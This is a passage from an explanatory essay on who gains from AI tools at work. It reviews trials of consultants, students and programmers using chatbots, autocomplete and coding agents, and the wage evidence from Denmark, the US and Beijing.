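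Some beginners with ChatGPT also got a roadmap of topics to study and a suggested order. They averaged 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for beginners without the roadmap, and their scores varied less. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The improvement in the average is only weakly significant, but it suggests that employers can make some of the hard choices for their weaker staff.

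### Supplying an answer and judging one

These results fit together if AI helps the weak most when it supplies a usable answer, and helps the strong most when the user has to choose the problem, judge the advice or catch errors. A small example with made-up numbers illustrates this. Without AI, a weak worker solves a problem 60 percent of the time and a strong worker 80 percent. With AI, they both accept its answer unless they notice a mistake, in which case they solve the problem themselves. The weak worker notices 20 percent of mistakes and the strong worker 90 percent. Then:

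chance of success = p + (1 − p) × d × s

Here p is the chance that the AI is right, d is the share of its mistakes that the worker notices, and s is the worker's success rate without AI.

| How often the AI is right | Weak worker succeeds | Strong worker succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 95% | 96% | 99% | 3 points |
| 50% | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| 10% | 21% | 75% | 54 points |

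A very accurate AI helps both workers and almost eliminates the gap. An AI that is right half the time helps the strong worker and harms the weak one, who accepts mistakes they would not have made alone. An AI that is usually wrong harms both, and the weak worker more. With these numbers, the gap narrows whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. If both workers noticed the same share of the AI's mistakes, it could not widen the gap at any level of accuracy.

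The writing trial and BCG's shoe project resemble the 95 percent row, since people could submit the AI's draft almost unchanged. Support agents with suggested replies were in a similar position. The clothing case resembles the bottom row. The Kenya case resembles the row above it, because some of the advice was good and the owner had to work out which.

The Argentine trial also fits, because GPT-4.1 could do most of the diagnosis in its task. Diagnosing a business problem from a report sounds like a test of judgment, as the clothing case was. But who gains depends on whether the AI can do the work reliably, and the name of the skill is a poor guide to that.

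Anand and Idan's trial only partly supports the idea that gains depend on judging AI's answers. If they did, students who already knew the subject should have gained more, because they were better placed to spot errors, but they did not. Skill with AI may be separate from ordinary academic ability, in which case AI might change how people rank more than it widens existing gaps. Or the sample may have been too small to show the effect of prior knowledge.

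Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study by Choi and Schwarcz in which AI greatly helped the weakest law students on exams but made the strongest do worse. This result also doesn't fit the simple version of the pattern, in which strong students gain a little. The formula does allow for losses if strong students trust the AI too much and replace their own good answers with worse ones.

This after-the-fact explanation draws on a handful of trials that differ in country, task and measure of success. Only the BCG trial varied the type of task while keeping the tool and the workforce the same.

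### What newer models change

GPT-3.5 and the spring 2023 version of GPT-4 are outdated, and the size of the gains they produced is not a reliable guide to what current models do. In 2023, Noy and Zhang already noted that newer versions of ChatGPT made fewer factual errors and that some could check facts online. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. The clothing case shows what happens when people trust an AI that is wrong, but it is not evidence that current models would make the same mistake.

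As models improve, workers doing any fixed task move up the table, from the bottom row towards the 95 percent row, and the gap between workers should narrow. GPT-4.1's success with the Argentine business problems is consistent with this. However, Cruces and colleagues wrote those problems for the general public, and BCG's case was based on one the firm uses in job interviews.

Jobs also change as AI improves. Once AI can reliably draft the launch plan for a shoe, consultants spend their time deciding whether the client should sell shoes at all and noticing when a polished plan rests on a false assumption. Stronger workers gain more on those parts of the job. Programmers who direct coding agents already spend much of their time on such work, setting goals and checking results. Cruces and colleagues warn that more capable models could weaken or even reverse the narrowing they found.

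## Programming: who gains from autocomplete and who gains from agents

Most trials of AI test one tool at one moment, so their results may not hold for later models. In programming, however, researchers have studied several generations of tools. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant, came out in June 2022 and worked as autocomplete, suggesting the next few lines as a programmer typed. Since early 2025 many programmers have also used agents, which take an instruction in plain English, edit files across a project, run the code and fix their own mistakes. Programmers' work is also unusually well documented, because platforms such as GitHub log their changes.

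### The first trials of autocomplete

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and paid them between $20 and $160 depending on their speed. They gave 45 programmers, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less than the 161 minutes the others took. With so few people, the true share of time saved could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. Three of the four researchers worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

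Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. Each extra year of experience was associated with saving about eight fewer minutes, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But people who programmed for more hours a day also gained more, and that result is stronger. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that AI cut the time 96 Google engineers spent on a complex task by about 21 percent, again with a wide margin of error. Engineers who spent more of their day on code were also faster with AI. So even in these early trials, having less practice did not consistently mean gaining more.

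The 56 percent figure was widely repeated, but according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, every later study of a broader group found a smaller gain. The largest of these, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), analysed experiments with a total of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave Copilot to a random group first and to everyone else later. The main measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposals to add a finished piece of work to a shared project.

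Many programmers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5 percent. Cui and colleagues therefore had to estimate the effect on people who used the tool. Suppose 40 percent of the people who get an offer use the tool and nobody else does. If the group with the offer completes 10 percent more tasks, the users must have gained about 25 percent, because the offer did nothing for the rest.

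Using this method, Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot users completed 26 percent more pull requests, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 46 percent. The estimates for the three companies range from 18 to 54 percent, and only Microsoft's is clearly different from zero. Quality did not obviously decline at Microsoft, but at Accenture the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by about 17 percent.

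Only Microsoft supplied data on who gained:

| Microsoft programmers | Lower group's gain in pull requests | Higher group's gain |
|---|---|---|
| By time at the company | 39% | 13% |
| By seniority of their job | 40% | 7% |
| By output before the trial | 33% | 24% |

All three comparisons favour the people lower down, but any of the differences could be due to chance. The smallest difference is by earlier output, the measure closest to how the customer support studies measured skill. Time at Microsoft is also a poor measure of experience, since a new hire may have programmed elsewhere for twenty years.

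Cui and colleagues get a clearer result when they measure the effect of being offered Copilot, whether or not people used it. The offer raised pull requests by 15 percent among newer staff and lowered them by 5 percent among longer-serving staff, a statistically significant difference. But newer staff were also more likely to take up the tool, so the comparison mixes differences in uptake with differences in how much the tool helped those who used it. The evidence that autocomplete helped juniors most is therefore suggestive, and weaker than people often assume.

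### Beginners on GitHub used AI more and gained less

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python code and ran it on more than 30 million contributions to public GitHub projects by about 160,000 people between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States. People who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced.

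Daniotti and colleagues then compared each American programmer's output across quarters as their use of AI changed. They measured output in commits, which are saved sets of related changes. An increase in AI use from zero to 29 percent was associated with 3.6 percent more commits on average. Senior programmers made 6.2 percent more, while early-career programmers showed no clear change. Only the senior group started using unfamiliar software libraries, the ready-made components that programmers build on.

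In a 2025 draft, Daniotti and colleagues reasoned that heavier AI use by newcomers would, other things equal, narrow the productivity gap. Their published results undercut this, which suggests that adoption figures are poor evidence of who benefits. The researchers suspect that senior programmers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

These are correlations, and people may use AI more in quarters when they are busy anyway. The detector's errors also bias the estimated gains towards zero. If newcomers write fewer functions for the detector to classify, this bias would be larger for them than for the senior group, and would explain some of the difference between the groups.

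Both results could also be right. Microsoft selects its junior programmers carefully, and a colleague, often a more senior one, reviews their work before it goes into the product. If a junior accepts a bad suggestion from Copilot, the reviewer may catch it, so the firm supplies the judgment, discussed in the previous section, that a beginner lacks. A newcomer to GitHub may be a student working alone, with no reviewer.

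### Experts working on their own code

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large, well-known public projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks those projects needed, each about two hours long, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them faster.

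The trial included no beginners, so it can't directly show how AI affects the gap between strong and weak programmers. But it fits the early pattern, in which the best workers gain little or even lose. An expert on a familiar project already knows where everything is and why, while the AI has to work it out. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent.

It is also out of date. METR repeated the trial in late 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, according to a blog post by Dubach. Programmers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include a slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), puts the speedup at 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where programmers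 had expected AI to save a lot of time.

These numbers probably understate the benefit. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where it helps most. Some potential participants refused to join at all. METR (2026) had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have changed who took part. Some programmers now ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on a single task was no longer a good measure of how fast they worked. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

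### From suggestions to agents

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the broadest comparison of autocomplete with agents, covering more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. It examines autocomplete in 2022 and two kinds of agent in 2025. A programmer watches the first kind work and approves its changes along the way. The second kind works alone, sometimes for a long time, and returns a finished pull request.

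Nobody assigned these tools at random. Demirer and colleagues matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active programmer from exactly one year earlier, when secret use of the same tool was less of a worry. They then compared how the two people's output changed over the following 30 weeks. These are the effects in weeks 21 to 30:

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
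|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The last column gives the headline numbers, a rise of about 180 percent in commits but only 30 percent in releases (versions of a program published for people to use). These numbers add up estimates for different people in different years, so they do not describe any one group that Demirer and colleagues followed throughout.

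People often adopt a new tool when they are about to start a big project, which would make any tool seem to raise output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker's adopters made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Even if Docker caused none of that increase, the effect measured for supervised agents was several times larger. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effect also rose sharply when a better model came out in November 2025, which is hard to explain by enthusiasm alone.

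Demirer and colleagues cite two other studies that find smaller gains from agents, of 35 to 40 percent. One is Sarkar's 2026 study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They also cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that after new models came out in late 2025, Cursor users sent agents 44 percent more messages a week, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks.

To see who gained, Demirer and colleagues divided programmers into quarters by how many commits they made before adopting the tool:

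| Earlier activity | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

On this measure, the less active people gain most from every generation of tools, so agents have not reversed the early result. Demirer and colleagues sorted people in a way designed to avoid regression to the mean.

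But these percentages apply to very different starting points. With supervised agents, the least active quarter went from about 0.4 commits a week to 1.3, and the most active quarter went from about 21 to 34. The ratio between the two groups roughly halved, but the difference grew from about 20 commits a week to 32.

Low public activity also doesn't necessarily mean low skill. Someone who makes one public commit every two weeks might be a beginner, or an excellent engineer whose main work is in a company's private repositories. An agent may make it worthwhile for that engineer to spend an evening on a neglected side project. Their public commits would then rise by a large percentage, but this would not be evidence that weaker programmers are catching up.

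### Why so little of the extra code reached users

In the first table, the gains mostly shrink at each step from lines of code to releases. Someone still has to decide what the software should do, check that the new code works, fit it into the rest of the project and judge whether it is ready. Demirer and colleagues treat software as a chain of six stages, each combining the previous stage's output with further effort. How much of a gain carries over to the next stage depends on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of that effort.

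This is the elasticity of substitution from the race model, here between code and human effort. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort, as a second left shoe is useless without a right one. Above 1, plentiful code could largely replace the missing effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is close to the first case.

With their estimates, the rule for passing a gain from one stage to the next is:

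gain at this stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which output rose at the previous stage, and the exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25. The 0.75 is the estimated weight of the previous stage's output, and the remaining 0.25 is the weight of the effort added at this stage. If a tool doubles the amount of code and people spend no more time on anything else, output rises 43 percent at the next stage, 25 percent at the one after that, and only 8 percent by release. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by 9 percent.

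Demirer and colleagues chose these numbers to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, so the good fit there is expected. They also assume that every stage works the same way, and they call the exercise suggestive. For supervised agents, the rule predicts far too small a rise in files, commits and pull requests, probably because agents help with later stages too. The bottleneck seems to be moving to later stages as the tools improve, so 0.25 is not a permanent limit on what AI can do for software.

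Apps may face another bottleneck after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people have no time to find them.

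Employers have little reason to base wages on commits alone. If AI triples a junior programmer's commits but the team can't review them any faster, the reviewer becomes harder to replace, even though it is the junior whose measured productivity has risen. Economists who expect rising rewards for top expertise rely on the same reasoning.

### What people bring to an agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what kind of knowledge helps someone direct an agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people without a coding background can use it.

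A Claude model read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who tended to correct whom. Users did not need to know how to program to rate highly. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert by saying exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and noticing the case it gets wrong.

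The strictest measure of success required both that the session achieved its aim and that there was hard evidence of this, such as passing tests. Anthropic adjusted the results by expertise for the kind of task, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software:

| Share of sessions | Novices | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
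| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, with only a little more between intermediate and expert, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most of the benefit. Experts also got more out of each instruction. Claude took about 12 actions in response to a typical request from an expert, compared with five for a novice.

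Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. The managers' lead may partly reflect politeness, since a user saying "that works" counts as evidence of success.

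The division of labour within a session helps to explain this. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Coding skill therefore matters less, but a user's understanding of what the code is for still matters.

The expertise result has a circularity problem because the same model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, Claude may correct a confused user, who then looks like a novice because of the failure. The occupation result is less vulnerable to this problem, but people outside software may attempt easier programs, and the lawyers and scientists who try Claude Code are probably more technical than their colleagues. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

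More importantly for wage gaps, the study doesn't compare these users with people working without AI. Experts succeed about twice as often as novices when both have an agent, but without one the novices might not have succeeded at all. If so, the agent narrowed the gap, though a large one remains. The title's "persistent returns to expertise" fairly describes the remaining gap but doesn't indicate whether it used to be bigger.

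### Which skill counts

Agents seem to have changed which skill separates strong programmers from weak ones, more than they have reversed the early result. Here is an invented example of three programmers, with the hours each needs to finish one feature. The agent cuts everyone's coding time to half an hour and changes nothing else.

| | Deciding what to build | Writing code | Checking | Total without agent | Total with agent |
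|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Junior A, slow at coding | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 | 8.5 |
| Junior B, quick at coding but poor at checking | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 10.5 |

The senior is 2.5 times as fast as junior A without the agent and 1.9 times as fast with it. Against junior B, the senior's lead grows from 1.9 times to 2.3 times. With the agent, junior A also overtakes junior B. Agents would therefore appear to narrow the skill gap in a trial whose juniors were like A and widen it in one whose juniors were like B.

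The real studies look like a mixture of the two. The small gap between occupations in Anthropic's data suggests that agents help people whose main weakness is coding, like junior A. The early-career programmers in Daniotti and colleagues' study used AI heavily without measurable gains, so they look more like junior B, although most of the data come from before agents. The attenuation that Demirer and colleagues found shows that the stages after writing code have become the bottleneck. It is plausible that senior people are better at those stages, but the study did not measure this, and any claim that agents favour experienced workers still needs that evidence.

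None of these studies randomly assigned agents within a group of beginners and experts and then measured the software they shipped. The models have also improved since the data ended in spring 2026, and better models may take over more of the checking. Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise starts to shrink, which would probably mean that models are supplying judgment that users now have to bring themselves.

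Until then, agents could affect different wage gaps in different ways. They may well narrow differences in output among people who already understand what they are building. They also make the ability to write code less scarce, which could weaken programmers' position relative to other professions and give firms less reason to hire juniors for routine coding. People with neither coding skill nor knowledge of the subject gain the least from agents, and many people at the start of a career have neither.

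## From productivity to pay: what wage data show since 2022

Most trials of AI measure output, such as solved problems, grades or commits, rather than pay. Changes in output can pass through to pay fully or not at all, depending on how employers set pay and on the wider market.

### One gain in output, four effects on pay

Suppose a novice technician completes two repairs an hour and earns $12, while a veteran completes four and earns $24. An AI tool raises the novice's output to three repairs and does nothing for the veteran, so the ratio of their output falls from 2.0 to 1.3. With these invented numbers, their hourly pay could change in at least four ways:

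| | Novice | Veteran | Pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | $12 | $24 | 2.0 |
| (a) Piece rates | $18 | $24 | 1.3 |
| (b) Hourly pay by tenure | $12 | $24 | 2.0 |
| (c) Piece rates, and the price of a repair falls | $12 | $16 | 1.3 |
| (d) The employer gains power over novices' pay | $13.50 | $24 | 1.8 |

In case (a), the employer pays $6 per repair, so the novice gets the full value of the extra repair and the pay gap narrows exactly as much as the output gap.

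In case (b), pay depends on years of service, so neither wage changes and the employer keeps the gain, at least until the novice negotiates a raise or gets a better offer elsewhere. Many real jobs fall between (a) and (b), such as those of the support agents who earned an hourly wage plus bonuses.

In case (c), every repair firm gets the tool, but customers want few extra repairs. Competition pushes prices down by a third, and the piece rate falls from $6 to $4. The pay gap narrows as much as in case (a), but only because the veteran earns less. The novice works faster for the same pay, and customers benefit from the lower prices.

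Case (d) involves employer wage-setting power, or monopsony, which is a firm's ability to pay less than a worker's output is worth because the worker has few other offers. A standard formula is:

wage = value of the worker's output ÷ (1 + 1/ε)

Here ε measures how strongly a firm's supply of workers responds to its pay. If ε is 2, a firm that pays 1 percent less ends up with about 2 percent fewer workers. Suppose each repair is worth $9 to the employer and ε is 2. The employer pays two thirds of what each technician produces, which gives the original $12 and $24. If ε stays at 2 when the tool arrives, the novice's output rises from $18 to $27 and pay rises from $12 to $18, so wage-setting power alone doesn't stop pay from rising with output. But if other firms now need fewer novices, the novice has fewer places to go. If the novice's ε falls to 1, the employer can pay half of $27, or $13.50,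 which is a 12.5 percent raise for 50 percent more output.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

Denmark has some of the best evidence on whether using AI raises workers' pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government earnings records. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software development, accounting, teaching and customer support.

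Chatbot users earned more than similar people in the same occupation who didn't use chatbots, by about 9 percent if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 4 percent otherwise. But users already earned more before ChatGPT came out, and the gap did not grow afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2 percent in either direction. They also found no clear effect in any single occupation, among people who used chatbots every day, or among people who said chatbots saved them over an hour a day.

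This is weaker evidence of low pass-through than it might seem. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put average time savings at 3 percent. Even if employers had passed on the whole gain, pay would have risen by only about 3 percent, which is barely outside the range the data can rule out. The result for people who said they saved an hour a day is stronger evidence, because that is an eighth of a normal working day. But workers may overestimate how much time they save, as METR's programmers did.

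Fixed pay scales, as in case (b), don't seem to be the whole explanation. Danish teachers have centralised pay agreements, while marketers and software developers negotiate individually and report larger time savings. Earnings did not respond in either group. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some people may accept the same pay because chatbots make their work easier or more pleasant. In their survey, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

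However, chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, especially IT support. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change occupation because the new job pays more, so chatbots may have caused little of this difference. But it suggests that AI could also help people with less expertise by getting them into a better-paid job instead of raising their pay in the old one. Teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of formal education, showed no such pattern. Switchers were also too few to affect average earnings.

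### Pay in exposed American occupations

The Danish earnings records end in December 2024, before coding agents spread. More recent American data point to lower pay, at least in relative terms. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares pay changes after ChatGPT's release in occupations with more and less AI exposure. It covers service industries that rely on knowledge work, such as finance, information and professional services.

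Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same industry using the government's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, which cover everyone in a job. They also compared occupations within the same firm using data from Revelio, a company that compiles job postings and online professional profiles. For instance, they might compare a bank's analysts with its security guards, so that a bad year for the bank affects both groups.

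The table gives the estimated difference in pay between an occupation near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) and one near the bottom (the 10th), relative to 2022:

| Wage measure | Year | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, official data | 2024 | −6.7% |
| Median hourly wage, official data | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Wages in job postings | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wages in new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |

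These declines are relative and adjusted for inflation, so exposed workers' pay may have grown more slowly than other people's rather than fallen. Azar and colleagues found no detectable change in employment in the official data, so pay seems to have adjusted before the number of jobs did.

The posted wages are more reliable than the starting wages, because Revelio estimates starting wages from job postings, salary websites, visa applications and survey data. The 2026 figures cover only the first half of the year.

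The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In the official data, Azar and colleagues find an average decline of 4.6 percent since 2022 when they give some occupations extra weight to make the more and less exposed ones easier to compare. Without that weighting, their estimate works out to roughly 1.3 percent over the same range of exposure. In the Revelio data, the average decline in starting wages shrinks from 5.8 percent to about 2.5 percent when every combination of firm, occupation and city counts equally. But the estimate nearly doubles under the strictest comparison, between groups with the same broad occupation whose detailed mix of jobs differed before ChatGPT.

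Starting wages fell most for junior staff. By 2026, the decline was 7.5 percent for junior positions, 3.2 percent for mid-level ones and 1.8 percent for senior ones, though the senior figure could easily be due to chance. Starting wages fell for junior staff of all ages, and the largest estimated decline was for those over 40, so youth does not explain the difference.

Oddly, the overall decline of 10.8 percent is larger than the decline at any of the three levels. This could be because new positions in exposed occupations shifted towards lower-paid grades, or because the separate estimates weight firms differently. If the mix of grades did shift, part of the 10.8 percent comes from a change in which jobs were on offer rather than from lower pay for the same job.

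### Fewer moves between employers

Workers in exposed occupations also changed employers less. The share who moved directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, or 29 percent of its earlier level. The share who left for a long spell without work did not clearly rise. Switching employers is an important way to get a raise, and the threat of it pushes employers to keep pay up.

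Azar and colleagues also found that workers became less likely to leave a low-paying firm for a better-paying one, especially in the most exposed occupations. They used this finding to estimate ε in the wage formula. For the most exposed fifth of the range, ε fell from about 10.3 to 5.9, which under the formula would lower pay from 91 to 85 percent of what a worker produces. Azar and colleagues present these calculations as illustrative because they rest on strong assumptions about how firms set pay.

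This resembles case (d), but weaker demand for labor can itself give firms more power to set wages. If AI reduces demand for certain tasks, the people who do them get fewer offers from other employers and become easier to underpay.

People who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8 to 9 percent higher than otherwise similar workers, but starting pay fell in the groups where these skills became more common. Workers with a skill can therefore earn more than their peers even as pay for the job as a whole falls. The premium may also reflect the kind of person who lists AI skills.

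### One gap narrows and another widens

The exposed occupations in these industries are often well paid, so if analysts' pay grows more slowly than security guards' pay, the pay gap between occupations narrows. Azar and colleagues suggest that AI may be starting to reverse the skill-biased technical change of recent decades.

A junior analyst's loss brings her pay closer to a security guard's, but it also widens the gap with her senior colleagues, because junior staff in exposed occupations lose more than senior staff. In the Revelio data, average starting pay is about 2.8 times as high in senior positions as in junior ones. If the 2026 estimates are right, that ratio would rise to about 3.0 in a highly exposed occupation.

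This is not what we would expect if pay simply followed the output gains in the experiments, where novices often improved most. Cases (c) and (d) fit better, since novices in both become more productive without earning much more. Alternatively, AI may be doing the junior tasks itself. Seniority isn't the same as skill, though, so the wage gap between strong and weak performers at the same level could still be narrowing.

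### Schooling pays less, early experience pays more

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) found a similar split in different data, the government's Current Population Survey through June 2026. It estimated how much more people in the same occupation earn for each extra year of schooling or experience, and compared the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes lawyers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers and waiters.

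Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of schooling in the exposed occupations was associated with about 7.5 percent higher pay. Afterwards, this premium fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the comparison group. By this estimate, the premium for four extra years of schooling fell from about 35 percent to about 32 percent. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think AI supplies the kind of knowledge that schools teach and people can write down, making that knowledge less scarce.

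Pay now rises faster with experience early in a career and more slowly late in it. For someone three years into a career, the pay gain from one more year rose by 0.26 percentage points. At 15 years it barely changed, and at 25 years it fell by 0.12 points. Beginners are therefore further behind colleagues with a few years' experience. Added together, the yearly changes widened the gap between a new entrant and someone with 15 years' experience by almost 3 percent, and shrank the advantage of 35 years' experience over 15 by a little over 2 percent.

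Average pay in exposed occupations also fell. The estimated relative loss is 3.2 percent for a worker with 16 years of schooling, roughly a bachelor's degree, and 15 years of experience. Because pay in these occupations now rises more steeply with experience, the estimates imply a loss of about 6 percent for a similar graduate just starting out. This broadly agrees with the Revelio data, which also show larger losses for junior staff.

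These estimates are less certain because the survey withholds the exact pay of top earners, who make up 11.5 percent of the exposed group and 0.7 percent of the comparison group, and the rules for withholding it changed in 2023. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate the missing earnings with a statistical model. When they use the Census Bureau's substitute values instead, the return to schooling falls less, but the change in the experience pattern remains. They also cite a paper by Absawy that uses the same survey but finds a rising education premium, and they attribute the disagreement partly to its treatment of top earners.

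### Which exposed occupations lose

*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, by Davis at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found no overall relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth since 2022 across 205 American occupations. But the relationship varied with an occupation's experience premium, which is how much more its experienced workers earn than its new entrants. The median premium is 40 percent. It is under 10 percent for ticket agents and over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts.

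In occupations with no experience premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium, there was no clear effect. In occupations with very high premiums, the same increase was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. Davis attributes this pattern to AI replacing textbook knowledge but complementing judgment that people gain through practice. If he is right, AI could widen the pay gap between occupations such as law and ticket sales, even though both involve tasks that AI can do.

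Davis concludes that experience is becoming more valuable in exposed occupations, but he measured wage growth for whole occupations, not separately for beginners and veterans. Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a firm has five junior staff on $30 an hour and five seniors on $60, for an average of $45. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to almost $49.

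### Job postings in Beijing

In Beijing, generative AI appears to have held down wages mainly at the top. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, analysed about 5 million job postings from 2018 to 2024 and compared neighbourhoods instead of occupations. Where a neighbourhood's jobs were one standard deviation more exposed to AI in 2018, posted wages after 2022 were about 14 percent lower than they otherwise would have been. High-exposure areas include the city's technology and finance districts, so this effect narrowed the gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods.

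The estimate for 2023 is a fall of 17.5 percent, which is very large for a technology that most firms had barely begun to use. The estimate for 2024 is smaller and no longer statistically significant. Wages in high-exposure areas had already peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT, during a regulatory crackdown on Chinese technology firms. He and colleagues control for that crackdown, the pandemic recovery and the property slump, but only through each neighbourhood's mix of industries.

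The researchers argue that AI lets less skilled people do skilled work and that graduates are crowding into too few good jobs. When they tested these explanations against the change in wages after 2022, neither result was statistically significant. A neighbourhood's average wage also depends on which jobs firms advertise there, so a drop doesn't prove that pay fell for the same job.

### Payroll records show little change

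American payroll records seem to contradict the findings of Azar and colleagues. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers through June 2026. It found that base pay followed much the same path in more and less exposed occupations at every age, even though employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen well behind.

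An obvious explanation is that Azar and colleagues' largest estimates are for new offers, while most payroll records cover people already in their jobs. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so changes in offers take time to affect average pay. If new hires made up a fifth of the workforce and their starting pay fell by 10 percent while everyone else's pay stayed the same, average pay would fall by only 2 percent in the first year.

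The difference between measuring new hires and measuring all workers doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at new hires separately, they found no obvious link between AI exposure and starting pay among young workers. For older hires, starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Azar and colleagues also found a decline in the official wage statistics, which cover all workers. Timing isn't an obvious explanation either, since the payroll and Revelio data both run to June 2026.

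Differences in what counts as pay may matter more. The payroll measure leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which are often a large part of pay in high-income jobs exposed to AI. A firm could cut bonuses while holding salaries steady, and the measure would not show it. Revelio's starting wages are partly estimates, and an advertised wage is not always what the person hired is paid.

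The samples differ too. Azar and colleagues studied only knowledge-intensive services, while the payroll data cover the whole economy but overrepresent large firms and manufacturers. Firm size alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Azar and colleagues found larger wage declines at larger firms. Selection could also hide a decline. If employers hire fewer beginners and choose only the strongest, average starting pay may not fall even though a typical applicant would get a worse offer than before.

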